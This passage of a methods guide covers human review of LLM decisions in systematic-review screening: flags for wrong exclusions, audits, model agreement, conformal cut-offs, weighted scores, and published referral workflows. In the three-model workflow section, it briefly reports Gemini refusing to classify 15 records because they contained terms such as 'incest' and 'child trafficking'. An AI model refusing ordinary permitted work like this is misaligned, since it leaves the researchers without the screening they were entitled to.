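A flag that finds every error and nothing else is useless if every replacement is also wrong, because *r* is then zero. For flagged exclusions, the first term needs a factor of 10, because each correction recovers a relevant paper.

### Three measures of a flag

A team can describe any flag with three numbers. The share of errors it catches shows what share it misses, the share of flagged cases that are errors determines whether a review is worth the effort, and the share of all cases it flags gives the reviewers' workload.

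Suppose the insomnia search returns 10,000 records, of which 300 are relevant. The model includes 800 records but excludes 60 of the relevant ones, so its recall is 240 out of 300, or 0.80. The checks flag 700 of its 9,200 exclusions, including 36 of the 60 relevant records.

| Exclusions | Records | Relevant | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 36 | 5.1% |
| Not flagged | 8,500 | 24 | 0.28% |
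| **All** | **9,200** | **60** | **0.65%** |

The flag covers 7.6% of all exclusions and 60% of the wrong ones. Of the flagged exclusions, 5.1% are wrong. If reviewers recover all 36 of these papers, recall rises to 276 out of 300, or 0.92. Checking the flagged records takes about 17 hours at 89 seconds each.

In this queue, 5.1% of the records are relevant, well above the 2% bar for exclusions. A random selection of 700 exclusions would contain only four or five relevant papers. Reviewers may still find the queue discouraging, because about 19 of every 20 records are irrelevant. Reviewing the queue would be worthwhile even if reviewers recovered only 80% of the missed papers and wrongly kept 5% of the irrelevant records. The benefit per record would then be 10 × 0.051 × 0.8 − 0.949 × 0.05, or about 0.36 units, compared with 0.2 units for the review itself.

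By the same reasoning, reviewing the 8,500 unflagged exclusions is not justified. Reading them would take 210 hours, which would be worthwhile only if one missed paper counted for more than about 70 irrelevant ones. The model's decisions on the 24 relevant papers among them were consistent, and its reasons passed every check.

The three measures can mislead if a team calculates them for inclusions and exclusions together. *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening* (Disher, Janoudi and Rada, 2024) examined Loon Lens, a screening system that rates its confidence in each decision from low to very high. The rating depends on which of the system's component agents took part, how many did, and how confident they were. On 3,796 records from eight drug reviews, decisions with low or medium confidence made up 5.1% of the total but contained 60.6% of the errors.

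Nearly all of those errors were wrong inclusions. The next table shows inclusions and exclusions separately, calculated from the percentages that Disher and colleagues report.

| Low or medium confidence | Share of errors caught | Share of flags that are errors | Share of cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusions | 102 of 167 | 70% | 145 of 451 |
| Exclusions | 1 of 3 | 2% | 49 of 3,345 |

Reviewing the flagged records would have raised precision from 63% to 81%, saving many full-text readings, but recall only from 98.95% to 99.3%. The system missed just three relevant papers, so these figures provide little evidence of how well its confidence ratings would catch wrong exclusions by a weaker screener.

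### Auditing the records that no check flagged

No check can reveal the 24 consistent errors in the example, so a person has to read some of the unflagged exclusions. The team should choose them at random, because only a random sample allows it to estimate how many relevant papers remain in the rest.

Suppose reviewers audit 600 of the 8,500. On average, such a sample contains 1.7 of the 24 relevant papers. The chance that it contains none is about

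(1 − 600/8,500)²⁴ ≈ 0.17

so roughly one audit in six would find nothing. The team could not conclude that nothing was there. If 0.5% of the unflagged exclusions were wrong, a sample of 600 would still come up empty about 5% of the time. A clean audit therefore only bounds the error rate near 0.5%, or about 42 records, and with 42 missed papers the recall would be 0.87.

Making the audit larger helps only slowly. Reviewers would need to read about 1,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 24 papers. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.90, they would need to read about 780 records and find no relevant ones. They would find none only about 10% of the time, even though the true recall in the example is 0.92.

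*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software testing methods, included an audit of this kind. A model screened 2,245 records. Two researchers then screened 385 of them without seeing the model's labels or each other's. This set contained every record the model had kept and a sample of those it had excluded. The model had excluded one of the records that the researchers agreed to keep, which gives a recall of 99.1% on this set.

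That figure does not apply to the whole search, because the set included all the kept records but only some of the exclusions. One missed paper in the sample therefore represents several among all the exclusions. If the sample was proportional, it represents about eight, and the estimated recall falls to about 93% or less. A single case is too few for a precise estimate, but the team should always scale up the misses this way.

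Auditors should not rely on what other models kept. In the gaze review, Figalová and colleagues compared nine sets of screening decisions. Seven of the 316 records known to be relevant appeared in only one set, and each time that set came from a human workflow. They also warn that the recall figure leaves out any record that every workflow missed.

A team also needs a rule for when to stop screening with the current model and prompt. Madeyski and colleagues recommend setting the largest acceptable share of lost evidence in advance and, if the measured loss exceeds it, either changing the prompt or model or returning the screening to people. Unlike a flag on a single record, this rule applies to the whole review.

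### Does inconsistency predict error?

In the invented example, flagged exclusions are wrong 18 times as often as unflagged ones. It is largely unknown whether real contradictions predict errors as well. No screening study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported separate error rates for decisions that contradict the model's own criterion-level answers and decisions that agree with them.

The closest evidence comes from one of the fact-checking studies by Pavlíček and colleagues, where most verdicts that contradicted the model's own assessment of the evidence were wrong. Only about 1% of verdicts contained such a contradiction, so checking for them could have caught only a small share of the errors.

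Changes between runs provide more direct evidence on screening. If the gaze review team had flagged every record that the first GPT-5.4 run excluded and the second included, it would have flagged 55 of the first run's 638 exclusions. Of these 55, 27% were relevant, compared with 7% of the records that both runs excluded. The flagged exclusions were therefore about four times as likely to be wrong, but the flag would have missed most of the wrong exclusions because the second run repeated them.

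Sethi found an even stronger signal in small tests with Qwen2.5-3B. The program gave the model the same task in three other wordings and counted how often the answer stayed the same. This agreement separated right from wrong outcomes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

Even stable answers to hard questions are often wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a university course collected from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant asked every assigned question 50 times. The rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer was positive in every comparison, but only 0.20 to 0.59.

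GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least reliable sign that an answer was correct. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the common answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason first, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confidently wrong answer to every participant, although each had written a separate prompt. These are older models tested on unusually hard questions, but a screening model that always misreads a criterion would also give consistent wrong answers.

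*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model produced something with a given property, such as an invalid example of a concept, and later judged whether its output had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

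This does not contradict the evidence from the gaze review, because the comparison here is between models. Within one model's output, the contradictory decisions may be the most likely to be wrong, but a model that rarely contradicts itself may simply make the same errors more consistently. A team can therefore use contradictions to choose which records to read, but a low contradiction rate is a poor reason to choose a model.

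A team needs enough errors to measure how well its own flag works. In one of Sethi's tests, even a perfect flag could not have produced a significant result, because it could have corrected at most four errors and the statistical test needed at least six changed outcomes. In the invented search, a random pilot of 200 records contains about one wrong exclusion, and even 1,000 records contain only about six. Running the checks on papers already known to be relevant, such as those from earlier reviews of the subject, is more efficient. If the model wrongly excludes 20 out of 100 such papers, the team can count how many of the 20 fail a check. It then needs an ordinary sample to measure how many irrelevant records the same checks flag.

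### Confidence and disagreement between models

Many teams would rather have the model report its confidence, which takes almost no extra work. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested eight models, which gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each decision on two mental health reviews. The measure was the average gap between confidence and correctness, where 0 is perfect. On the first review, when decisions were judged against the records that people had sent to full-text reading, the gap ranged from 0.05 for Claude Sonnet to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini.

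They then had a second model check each record and the first model's decision, and averaged the two confidences. The gap shrank to about 0.1 on the first review and to between 0.05 and 0.08 on the second. But on the second review, keeping every record that either model included recovered only 31 of the 71 papers in the final review, the same number that the first model, Grok 4 Fast, had found alone. Calibration can be good despite such losses because 99% of the second review's 7,741 records were irrelevant, so a model that is very sure of every exclusion is nearly always right.

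Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested whether a model would revise decisions it had expressed uncertainty about. GPT-5.4 mini screened eight sets of records on drug classes. If it reported low or medium confidence, or used words such as "borderline" or "hard to say", the program prompted it to reconsider and showed it the output of a separate classifier. This happened for 22.2% of the records, and the model changed none of its decisions.

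Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that current models cannot sort out their own doubtful cases. Their result rules out this kind of second pass, at least for this model and prompt. The doubts may still have been informative, because a person might have changed some of those decisions. To find out, a team has to compare the error rate among the doubtful records with the rate among the rest. The prompt may also have contributed to the result, since the criteria they quote as an example consist of a drug class and the number of records.

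Disagreement between two models is usually a better reason for referral, provided that neither model receives the other's answer. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, used DeepSeek and Mistral models independently and sent their disagreements to people. Models from different developers can still share errors. In an exploratory test by Ding, two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict. A contradiction check and a second model can fail on the same record, but they check different things, so using both may help.

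### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

If the model gives each record a score for relevance, the team can choose a cut-off that keeps a stated share of the relevant records. *Conformal* methods do this with a set of labelled records and almost no assumptions about the model. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses one to catch false answers by a language model, and sets the cut-off using only answers known to be false. The equivalent for screening is to use only relevant records:

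1. People label a random sample of records and set the *n* relevant ones aside.
2. The model scores these records, and the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. If the team accepts losing a share *α* of the relevant records, the cut-off is the score in position *α* × (*n* + 1), rounded down.
4. The program excludes only records that score below the cut-off, and people read the rest.

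With 99 relevant records and a permitted loss of 5%, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score. A new relevant record is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it falls below the fifth-lowest score at most 5% of the time.

The method needs at least 19 relevant records for a recall of 95%. With fewer, the position rounds down to zero and the program cannot exclude anything. For 99%, it needs at least 99, and if 3% of the records in a search are relevant, people would have to label about 3,300 to find that many. The guarantee holds on average over many such samples, so the recall from a particular cut-off can fall below the target. The guarantee also does not limit the workload, because if the model's scores are uninformative, people must read nearly everything to meet the target.

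*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge model that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, it searches the web, and if that does not help, it flags the case for a person. The threshold limits the error rate among the verdicts the model gives, but this would be the wrong guarantee for screening. In the invented example, only 0.65% of the model's exclusions are wrong, so the model would meet a 1% limit while excluding a fifth of the relevant papers.

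Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple test of whether such a limit is within reach. Suppose the model is wrong on a share *μ* of all cases and the team wants an error rate of at most *α* among those it does not refer. Even if every referred case is an error, the share of referred cases must be at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

If a model has an average error of 0.24 and the target is 0.10, at least 15.6% of cases have to go to a person, no matter how good the score or how large the sample.

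The guarantee fails when the new records differ from the labelled ones. When Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error exceeded the target, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target. A review team that reused a cut-off from an earlier review would run the same risk, because the share of lost evidence varies so much between reviews. Even within one project, a cut-off without a formal guarantee can miss more records than intended. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall* reports a threshold that was chosen for high recall on one set of records but reached 83% recall on the next.

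Counting votes from several models also produces a score. Zabaleta and Lin report how precision and workload changed with the recall they required on their test set.

| Recall | Precision | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.275 | about 90% |
| at least 0.98 | 0.411 | 93.7% |
| at least 0.95 | 0.450 | 94.3% |

The first step down saves reviewers from reading roughly 70 abstracts for each relevant paper it misses, and the second saves them only about seven. A team that considers missing one relevant paper as bad as reading ten irrelevant abstracts should therefore take only the first step.

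### A weighted score for the whole procedure

To compare whole procedures, a team needs one score that reflects the different costs of the two errors. Madeyski and colleagues propose a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they abbreviate to WMCC. It counts every relevant record *w* times, whether the model kept it or lost it, and every irrelevant record once. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four cells of the confusion matrix, the formula is

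WMCC = (*w*·TP·TN − *w*·FP·FN) / √[(*w*·TP + FP)(*w*·TP + *w*·FN)(TN + FP)(TN + *w*·FN)]

With *w* = 1, this is the ordinary coefficient. The default is *w* = 10. On the health review from the first section, Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Llama model, Athene 70B, have the same ordinary coefficient, 0.29. With the default weight, the 8B model scores 0.48 and the 70B model 0.40, because the 8B model missed fewer relevant papers (90 compared with 125).

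The choice of score can determine which model a team uses. For a software engineering review with 9,695 records, 515 of them relevant, Madeyski and colleagues found that a different model ranked first on each of three scores.

| Score | Best model | Evidence lost | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.3% | 213 |
| Ordinary coefficient | GPT-4.1 mini | 43.9% | 331 |
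| Weighted coefficient, *w* = 10 | GPT-4o | 5.8% | 1,743 |

The ordinary and weighted coefficients ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where both could be calculated. In those 12, the weighted winner overtook the other model at a weight between 1.1 and 6.4. Madeyski and colleagues take this as support for 10 as a cautious default. It shows that choosing, say, 8 instead of 10 would not have changed these winners, but not that 10 is the right weight for a missed paper. They acknowledge that they have no independent rationale for the number and that an earlier study used 30. They also point out that losing a badly flawed study matters less than losing a rigorous one, which no single weight can reflect.

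The score does not automatically include the cost of human review. The table applies it to the invented search in three ways.

| What the score counts | TP | FP | FN | WMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's decisions alone | 240 | 560 | 60 | 0.75 |
| All 700 flagged records as positives | 276 | 1,224 | 24 | 0.73 |
| Final decisions after a perfect review | 276 | 560 | 24 | 0.83 |

The second row follows the recommendation to count referred records as positives. The flags seem to make screening slightly worse in that row because it counts a quick look at a flagged abstract the same as a full irrelevant inclusion. The third row assigns no cost to the 700 reviews. With the costs assumed earlier, the reviews add 140 units and save 360, so the flags are worthwhile. They would no longer be worthwhile if reading an abstract cost more than about half as much as an irrelevant inclusion. A team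 should therefore report the number of referred records next to the score.

### Rerunning the model until its reply is consistent

A team with a long queue of flagged records may be tempted to repair the replies automatically, by rerunning the model on each record until its decision agrees with its answers and reasons. Nobody would then have to read the records.

A model can remove a contradiction without correcting the error. Suppose it answers "unclear" on IC3 but excludes the insomnia record. On the next run, it might keep "unclear" and include the record, which corrects the error. But it might instead change its IC3 answer to "no" and exclude the record again. The program accepts that reply too, because it is also consistent.

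Suppose that, for each of the 36 flagged papers in the invented example, a new run has a 20% chance of producing a consistent inclusion, a 60% chance of a consistent exclusion and a 20% chance of another contradiction. If the program reruns each paper until the contradiction disappears, on average it will include a quarter of the papers and exclude three quarters.

| | Human review of the flags | Rerunning until consistent |
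|---|---|---|
| Papers recovered, of 36 | 36 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Consistent wrong exclusions | 24 | 51 |
| Contradictions left | none unreviewed | none |

The repair improves recall a little, but it leaves 27 papers excluded. They came from a group in which one record in twenty was relevant, and nothing now distinguishes them from thousands of other exclusions that nobody plans to read. The repair also reduces the contradiction rate to zero, so the team can no longer use that rate to judge the prompt or the model.

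Rerunning a case may achieve little even with a near-perfect signal, as Sethi's small tests illustrate. The program replaced an answer whenever fewer than half of the reworded prompts reproduced it. This took 4.32 times as many calls as a single answer, and no outcome changed. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) introduces methods that make a model's answers about order in time and space consistent with one another, but acknowledges that the researchers had found no effective way to ensure that the answers also match reality.

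Reruns are still useful if the program keeps every reply. The program can then send a person any record that at least one run includes, as the routing rule at the start of this section requires, and keep the first reply and its contradiction on file. The tool by Kataoka and colleagues logs the model, settings, prompt version, criteria and time of each run. With such a log, a team can tell whether a consistent reply was the model's first or its fifth.

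## Screening workflows that refer cases to people, and their results

Published workflows use few of these checks. Most send a record to a human reviewer when two models, or a model and a person, reach different decisions about it. Unless the criteria allow both decisions, one must be wrong, so these records are worth reviewing. This rule misses relevant records that both screeners exclude.

### Disagreement as the trigger

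Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, tried this on a related task, rating published studies with three checklists. PRISMA covers what a systematic review reports, AMSTAR covers how rigorous its methods are, and PRECIS-2 covers how closely a clinical trial resembles ordinary care. Two people had already rated every item and agreed on joint ratings. The researchers paired one of these people with one model. They kept the rating if the two matched and sent the item to a second person if they didn't. Accuracy in the table is the share of ratings that match the joint ones.

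| Checklist | One person | One model | Person and model, where they agree | Items for a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA | 89–90% | 63–70% | 89–96% | 25–35% |
| AMSTAR | 89% | 53–74% | 91–95% | 27–30% |
| PRECIS-2 | 73–75% | 38–55% | 80–86% | 71–76% |

On PRECIS-2, most items still needed two people, so the model saved little work. The pairs' accuracy is probably overstated on all three checklists, because the person in each pair had helped set the joint ratings.

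Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, repeated the searches of 23 Cochrane reviews, which gave 119,695 records with abstracts, 271 of them on the reviews' final lists. If a model repeatedly returned an unreadable reply for a record, they counted its decision as "include". They combined the models in pairs, either *in parallel*, which keeps a record if at least one model includes it, or *in series*, which keeps it only if both do. The two rules differ only on records where the pair disagrees, which the parallel rule keeps and the series rule drops.

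GPT-4o found 90% of the eligible records and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 82%. Based on the reported figures, the two models disagreed on about 4,900 records, or 4% of the search, and 40 of these were eligible. If people had read every record the models disagreed on, recall could have reached 94%. Both models excluded another 17 eligible records, which nobody would have read. Only pairs that included GPT-3.5, with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, found all 271 eligible records. The best of these pairs correctly excluded just 42% of the records.

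Later studies have tried other combinations. Huotala and colleagues describe a two-model system by Thode and colleagues that reached 99% recall and 27% precision in software engineering. Figalová and colleagues cite work by Akinseloyin and colleagues in which averaging several cheap models' scores ranked records well, but having models debate or settle disputes did not consistently help.

### Three models that must agree

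In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) accept a decision only if three models from different developers all make it. They used GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all now old models, on the 2,514 records from their own review.

People first screen 10% to 20% of the records. Three reviewers independently judged 249 records and agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They refined the criteria, judged another 222 records and reached 0.82. They then agreed on a decision for all 471 and revised the prompt over 22 rounds until GPT-4 matched these decisions well. The other two models then received the finished prompt.

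All three models agreed on 402 of the 471 records and wrongly excluded one of the 50 relevant records among them. The team then applies a stop criterion, returning to ordinary screening if alpha on the agreed records is below 0.8 or F1 is below 0.9. Alpha was 0.94 and F1 was 0.95, so the team ran the models on the remaining 2,043 records, and all three agreed on 1,647.

The other 396 records, including 15 that Gemini had refused to classify because of terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking", went to a research assistant who did not see the models' decisions. The assistant disagreed with the majority of the models in 120 cases, which a subject expert helped to decide. In total, people read 867 records, or 34% of the search. Hilkenmeier and colleagues calculate that this saved over 70% of the 5,028 readings that two reviewers would need, but they assume two readers for the first 471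 records. With three, the saving is about 62%.

As a further check, the assistant screened the 1,647 records on which the models had agreed. The models had excluded one of the 187 that the assistant considered relevant (calculated by subtraction from the published totals). This is better evidence than the result on the first 471 records, because nobody had tuned the prompt on the 1,647. But it relies on one person's judgement, and any relevant record that both the assistant and the models excluded counts as a correct exclusion.

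The stop criterion is poorly suited to screening. Hilkenmeier and colleagues applied the full-agreement rule to four older datasets, and the last column below shows the results after applying their suggested thresholds.

| Dataset | Records with full agreement | Recall on these | F1 | Alpha | Stop criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 79% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | continue |
| Meijboom | 57% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | stop |
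| Menon | 61% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | continue |
| Measles | 82% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | continue |

The Meijboom dataset, which Hilkenmeier and colleagues present as an example of the safeguard working, was the only one of the four in which the models lost no relevant record. The rule would have let automation continue on two datasets where the models lost 12% and 15% of the relevant records. F1 and alpha count an irrelevant inclusion as heavily as a lost paper, and the models had kept many irrelevant records in the Meijboom data. Hilkenmeier and colleagues allow teams to choose other measures, and a minimum recall would be the obvious one to add, but checking it requires a large sample. With one miss among 50 relevant records, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

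### Two models that cannot see each other's answers

*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, the review of research on student evaluations, used pairs of models at two stages. At the abstract stage, 303 of the 1,105 provisionally included records with abstracts went to a person, who removed 223. The other 802 stayed in automatically.

The full-text results are more informative. Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro each read 957 papers without seeing the other's answers. For each paper, they assessed the criteria, quoted passages as evidence and proposed INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or REVIEW, with REVIEW meaning that the paper needed a person's judgement.

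To test the procedure, one of the researchers labelled 60 papers, 53 of them with a definite "include" or "exclude". The models agreed with each other on 51 of the 53. They wrongly included none of these 51, but they both excluded four of the 38 papers the researcher had included, a false-exclusion rate of 10.5%. DeepSeek wrongly excluded one other paper and Qwen none, so comparing their decisions would have exposed one of DeepSeek's five wrong exclusions and none of Qwen's four.

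The researcher's labels restored all five papers to the review, but only because those papers happened to be in the test sample. If the models made the same error at the same rate elsewhere, they would both have wrongly excluded about 50 papers, based on the 424 they both included. That estimate is rough because the test set was a convenience sample and the 95% interval for the false-exclusion rate runs from about 4% to 24%. The labels also came from one person, and in a separate check of 51 records, the two researchers agreed on only 36.

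### Workflows with an answer on each criterion

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to the one needed for a contradiction check. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout judged 1,888 records against three criteria, all of which a record had to meet. For each record, the models marked every criterion "met" or "not met", quoted evidence, gave a final decision and stated their confidence. A person decided the case when the models conflicted, when it was marked as uncertain or when the stated confidence was below 80%.

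People also labelled 150 records and judged 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 found 54 of the 80, a recall of 67.5%, and Llama 4 Scout found 64, or 80%. At these rates, either model working alone would miss at least a fifth of the relevant records. Wang and colleagues consider the models' performance strong, but added human review because neither model was perfect.

The recall of the whole workflow could be higher, depending on how many relevant records both models missed. Scout missed 16 and Llama 3.3 missed 26. If they never missed the same one, every miss caused a conflict, and a person could have corrected it. If Llama 3.3 also missed all 16 of Scout's, checking the conflicts would have left recall at 80%.

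The sample is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. Wang and colleagues describe it as random, and 53% of it was relevant, which would imply about 1,000 relevant records in the search, but only 390 went on to full-text reading. Either the sample had an unusually high share of relevant records, or the screening excluded most of the relevant records in the search.

Other reviews used a single model and differed in how much people read. In Mulleners, Juncker and colleagues (2025), *Safety and Efficacy of Vaccination During Lactation*, GPT-4 scored each of four criteria from 1 to 10, explained each score in a sentence and then chose inclusion, exclusion or "maybe". A person reviewed every decision, so the workflow needed no rule for referral. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort abstracts into five levels of relevance. A reviewer read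 only the titles at levels 2 and 3, and the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. The paper reports 100% sensitivity for this step.

A workflow that refers no cases to people can also do well on a suitable subject. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o screened papers for two updates of a review and kept every paper that the updates finally included. In simulation, this reduced the screening work by 79% and 86%.

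### The designs compared

The figures below can't be used to rank the workflows, because the tasks and reference standards differ. In two rows, recall is calculated only from the records on which the models agreed.

| Workflow | What sends a case to a person | What people saw | Result | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woelfle and colleagues (quality ratings) | A person and a model disagree | All items once, 25–76% of them twice | Accuracy 80–96% on agreed items | Joint ratings by two people |
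| Sanghera and colleagues (simulated, GPT-4o and Claude) | The two models disagree | 4% of records | Recall 94%, if people make no errors | Final lists of 23 Cochrane reviews |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues | Three models do not all agree | 34% of records, including calibration | Recall 98–99% on agreed records | Joint decisions for 402 records, one person for 1,647 |
| *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (full texts) | The two models disagree, or a case needs review | A labelled sample of 60, plus referred cases | Recall 89% on agreed papers | One person |
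| Wang and colleagues | Models conflict, uncertainty, or confidence below 80% | A reviewer checked output from both models | Recall 67.5% and 80% for the separate models | 150 records labelled by people |
| *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* | Relevance level of 2 or higher | Titles or abstracts, depending on level | Sensitivity 100% | The review's own validation |

None of these workflows refers a record because the model's decision contradicts its answers on the criteria, and no other published screening workflow seems to do so either. The emergency-department team could have used a program to compare the three answers it already had with the final decision and flag, for example, any record that met all three criteria but was labelled "not relevant". In the vaccination review, the team would first have had to decide what counts as a contradiction, since a score of 5 out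 of 10 neither meets nor fails a criterion.

The gap may exist partly because a team can avoid such contradictions altogether by having code compute the decision, as Mäntylä and colleagues recommend. But then there is no second decision to compare, so the team loses a signal it could have used to send some wrong answers to a person.

The closest example to a contradiction check is from a later stage of the review on student evaluations, when models extracted facts from the included papers. If two models disagreed about whether a paper reported something, a third model decided and had to copy a supporting passage for every "yes". If the passage was missing, a program changed the answer to "no", which happened to 347 of the 1,545 disputed answers. This rule tests an answer against its evidence, but it corrects the answer automatically instead of asking a person.

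### When several models make the same mistake

Referral by disagreement works best if models make their mistakes independently. If one model misses a share *a* of the relevant records and another independently misses a share *b*, the share missed by both is *a* × *b*. For two models that each miss 10%, that is only 1%.

The results on the Cochrane reviews show how far real models depart from this. The table converts the recall figures from Sanghera and colleagues into counts out of the 271 eligible records.

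| Pair of models | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26, 48 | 17 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26, 66 | 18 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B | 26, 43 | 13 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66, 48 | 30 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | 66, 43 | 23 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43, 48 | 23 | 7.6 |

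Each pair combined models from different developers but shared two to four times as many misses as they would if their errors were independent. Part of the overlap arose because some reviews were harder for all the models, but a team working on a hard review would still lose those papers. If the team used GPT-4o and checked its exclusions with Claude, disagreements between the two models would reveal 9 of GPT-4o's 26 misses.

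The overlap was larger in the student-evaluation review. Of the 38 relevant papers, Qwen wrongly excluded four and DeepSeek wrongly excluded the same four plus one more, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about 0.5 papers. Adding a third model does not necessarily solve the problem. In the Menon and measles datasets, all three models had to agree before a record was excluded, and they still excluded 15% of the relevant records in the agreed set for Menon and 12% for measles.

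Newer models also agree with one another much more than their accuracy would justify. Huotala and colleagues measured a mean agreement coefficient (AC1) of 0.83 between models for overall decisions in software engineering reviews. The coefficient is high partly because all the models correctly exclude many irrelevant papers. But the newer models wrongly excluded an average of 59% of the relevant papers, and if two models each exclude 59%, their errors must overlap on at least 18% of the relevant papers.

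Models share errors partly because they receive the same prompt and abstract. If two models both exclude the insomnia record for "follow-up too short", they agree, so nobody reads it unless it is flagged by another check, such as the requirement to quote evidence. No study seems to have measured how many shared errors would be caught by combining agreement with another check.

Disagreements can also help a team improve its prompt. Huotala and colleagues describe a study by Józwiak and colleagues in which experts labelled the 100 papers on which models disagreed most. Using these labels to improve the prompts raised recall for every model, by 3.7% to 37.1%. The method can fix a misreading shared by the models only if that misreading also causes some visible disagreement.

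The reference standard can also hide shared errors. In the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues, nobody established whether 272 of the 1,131 records were eligible, because 209 did not advance to full-text retrieval and the team could not obtain the other 63. The recall figures leave out any relevant records among those 272.

### A trial inside Cochrane reviews

*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a larger study, now under way, that runs AI tools alongside the usual human process while teams update real Cochrane reviews. Because people screen the same search results by the conventional method, the study can detect relevant papers that an AI tool excludes without indicating uncertainty.

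Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes a planned study of 10 to 15 review updates that uses block randomisation to allocate the tools. The study compares conventional, semi-automated and fully automated work on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. It also repeats each fully automated task ten times within a day to measure stability. Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and keeps five others in reserve.

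Under CESAR's stop rule, a screening tool leaves the study if its estimated recall is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Both Llama models in the emergency-department review would fail, since their upper limits were 77% and 87%. Qwen's recall of 34 out of 38 would narrowly pass, because the interval for so few papers is wide and its upper limit is about 96%. The rule removes clearly inadequate tools, but passing it on a small review is weak evidence that a tool is good enough.

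The study will also measure whether errors change a review's conclusions. Gartlehner says in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified this. One small example comes from the review on student evaluations, where leaving out the five papers that its models missed would have changed the main percentages by at most 0.8 points. That review included 421 studies, so five made little difference, but several of the Cochrane reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used had fewer than five eligible records in total. Cochrane aimed to have CESAR's results in the latter part of 2026.

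## How people judge the referred cases

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person catches the error. In the insomnia search, reviewers receive 700 flagged exclusions, 36 of which are relevant papers. A reviewer who sees "exclude, follow-up too short" above every abstract and agrees each time will spend 17 hours and recover none of the 36.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people followed wrong advice, or overlooked a problem because the machine had not pointed it out. A reviewer might likewise confirm a wrong exclusion, or check only the criterion named in the flag and miss that the model also misread another.

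### Deciding before seeing the model's reply

Adjudication is an independent check if the reviewer decides first and sees the model's reply afterwards. The steps are:

1. The screen shows the record and the criteria, without the model's decision, its rationale or the reason for the flag.
2. The reviewer answers each criterion, decides, and writes a one-sentence reason. The program stores this so that nobody can overwrite it.
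3. The program shows the model's decision, answers and rationale, and names the check that failed.
4. The reviewer confirms or changes the decision. Any change needs its own reason, which must point to a passage in the record.

For the insomnia record that does not mention follow-up, the reviewer would answer "unclear" on IC3, keep the record and write "follow-up not reported, check full text". A reviewer who had first read "follow-up too short" might have searched the abstract for a short period, mistaken the length of the course for the follow-up period, and agreed with the exclusion. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely too much on a recommendation if they decide before seeing it.

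Reviewers can sometimes infer the model's decision from a record's presence in the queue. The insomnia team's rule requires human review only for exclusions, so reviewers would know that the model had excluded every record they saw. The team can prevent this by adding some records that the model included.

### Experiments on advice and written reasons

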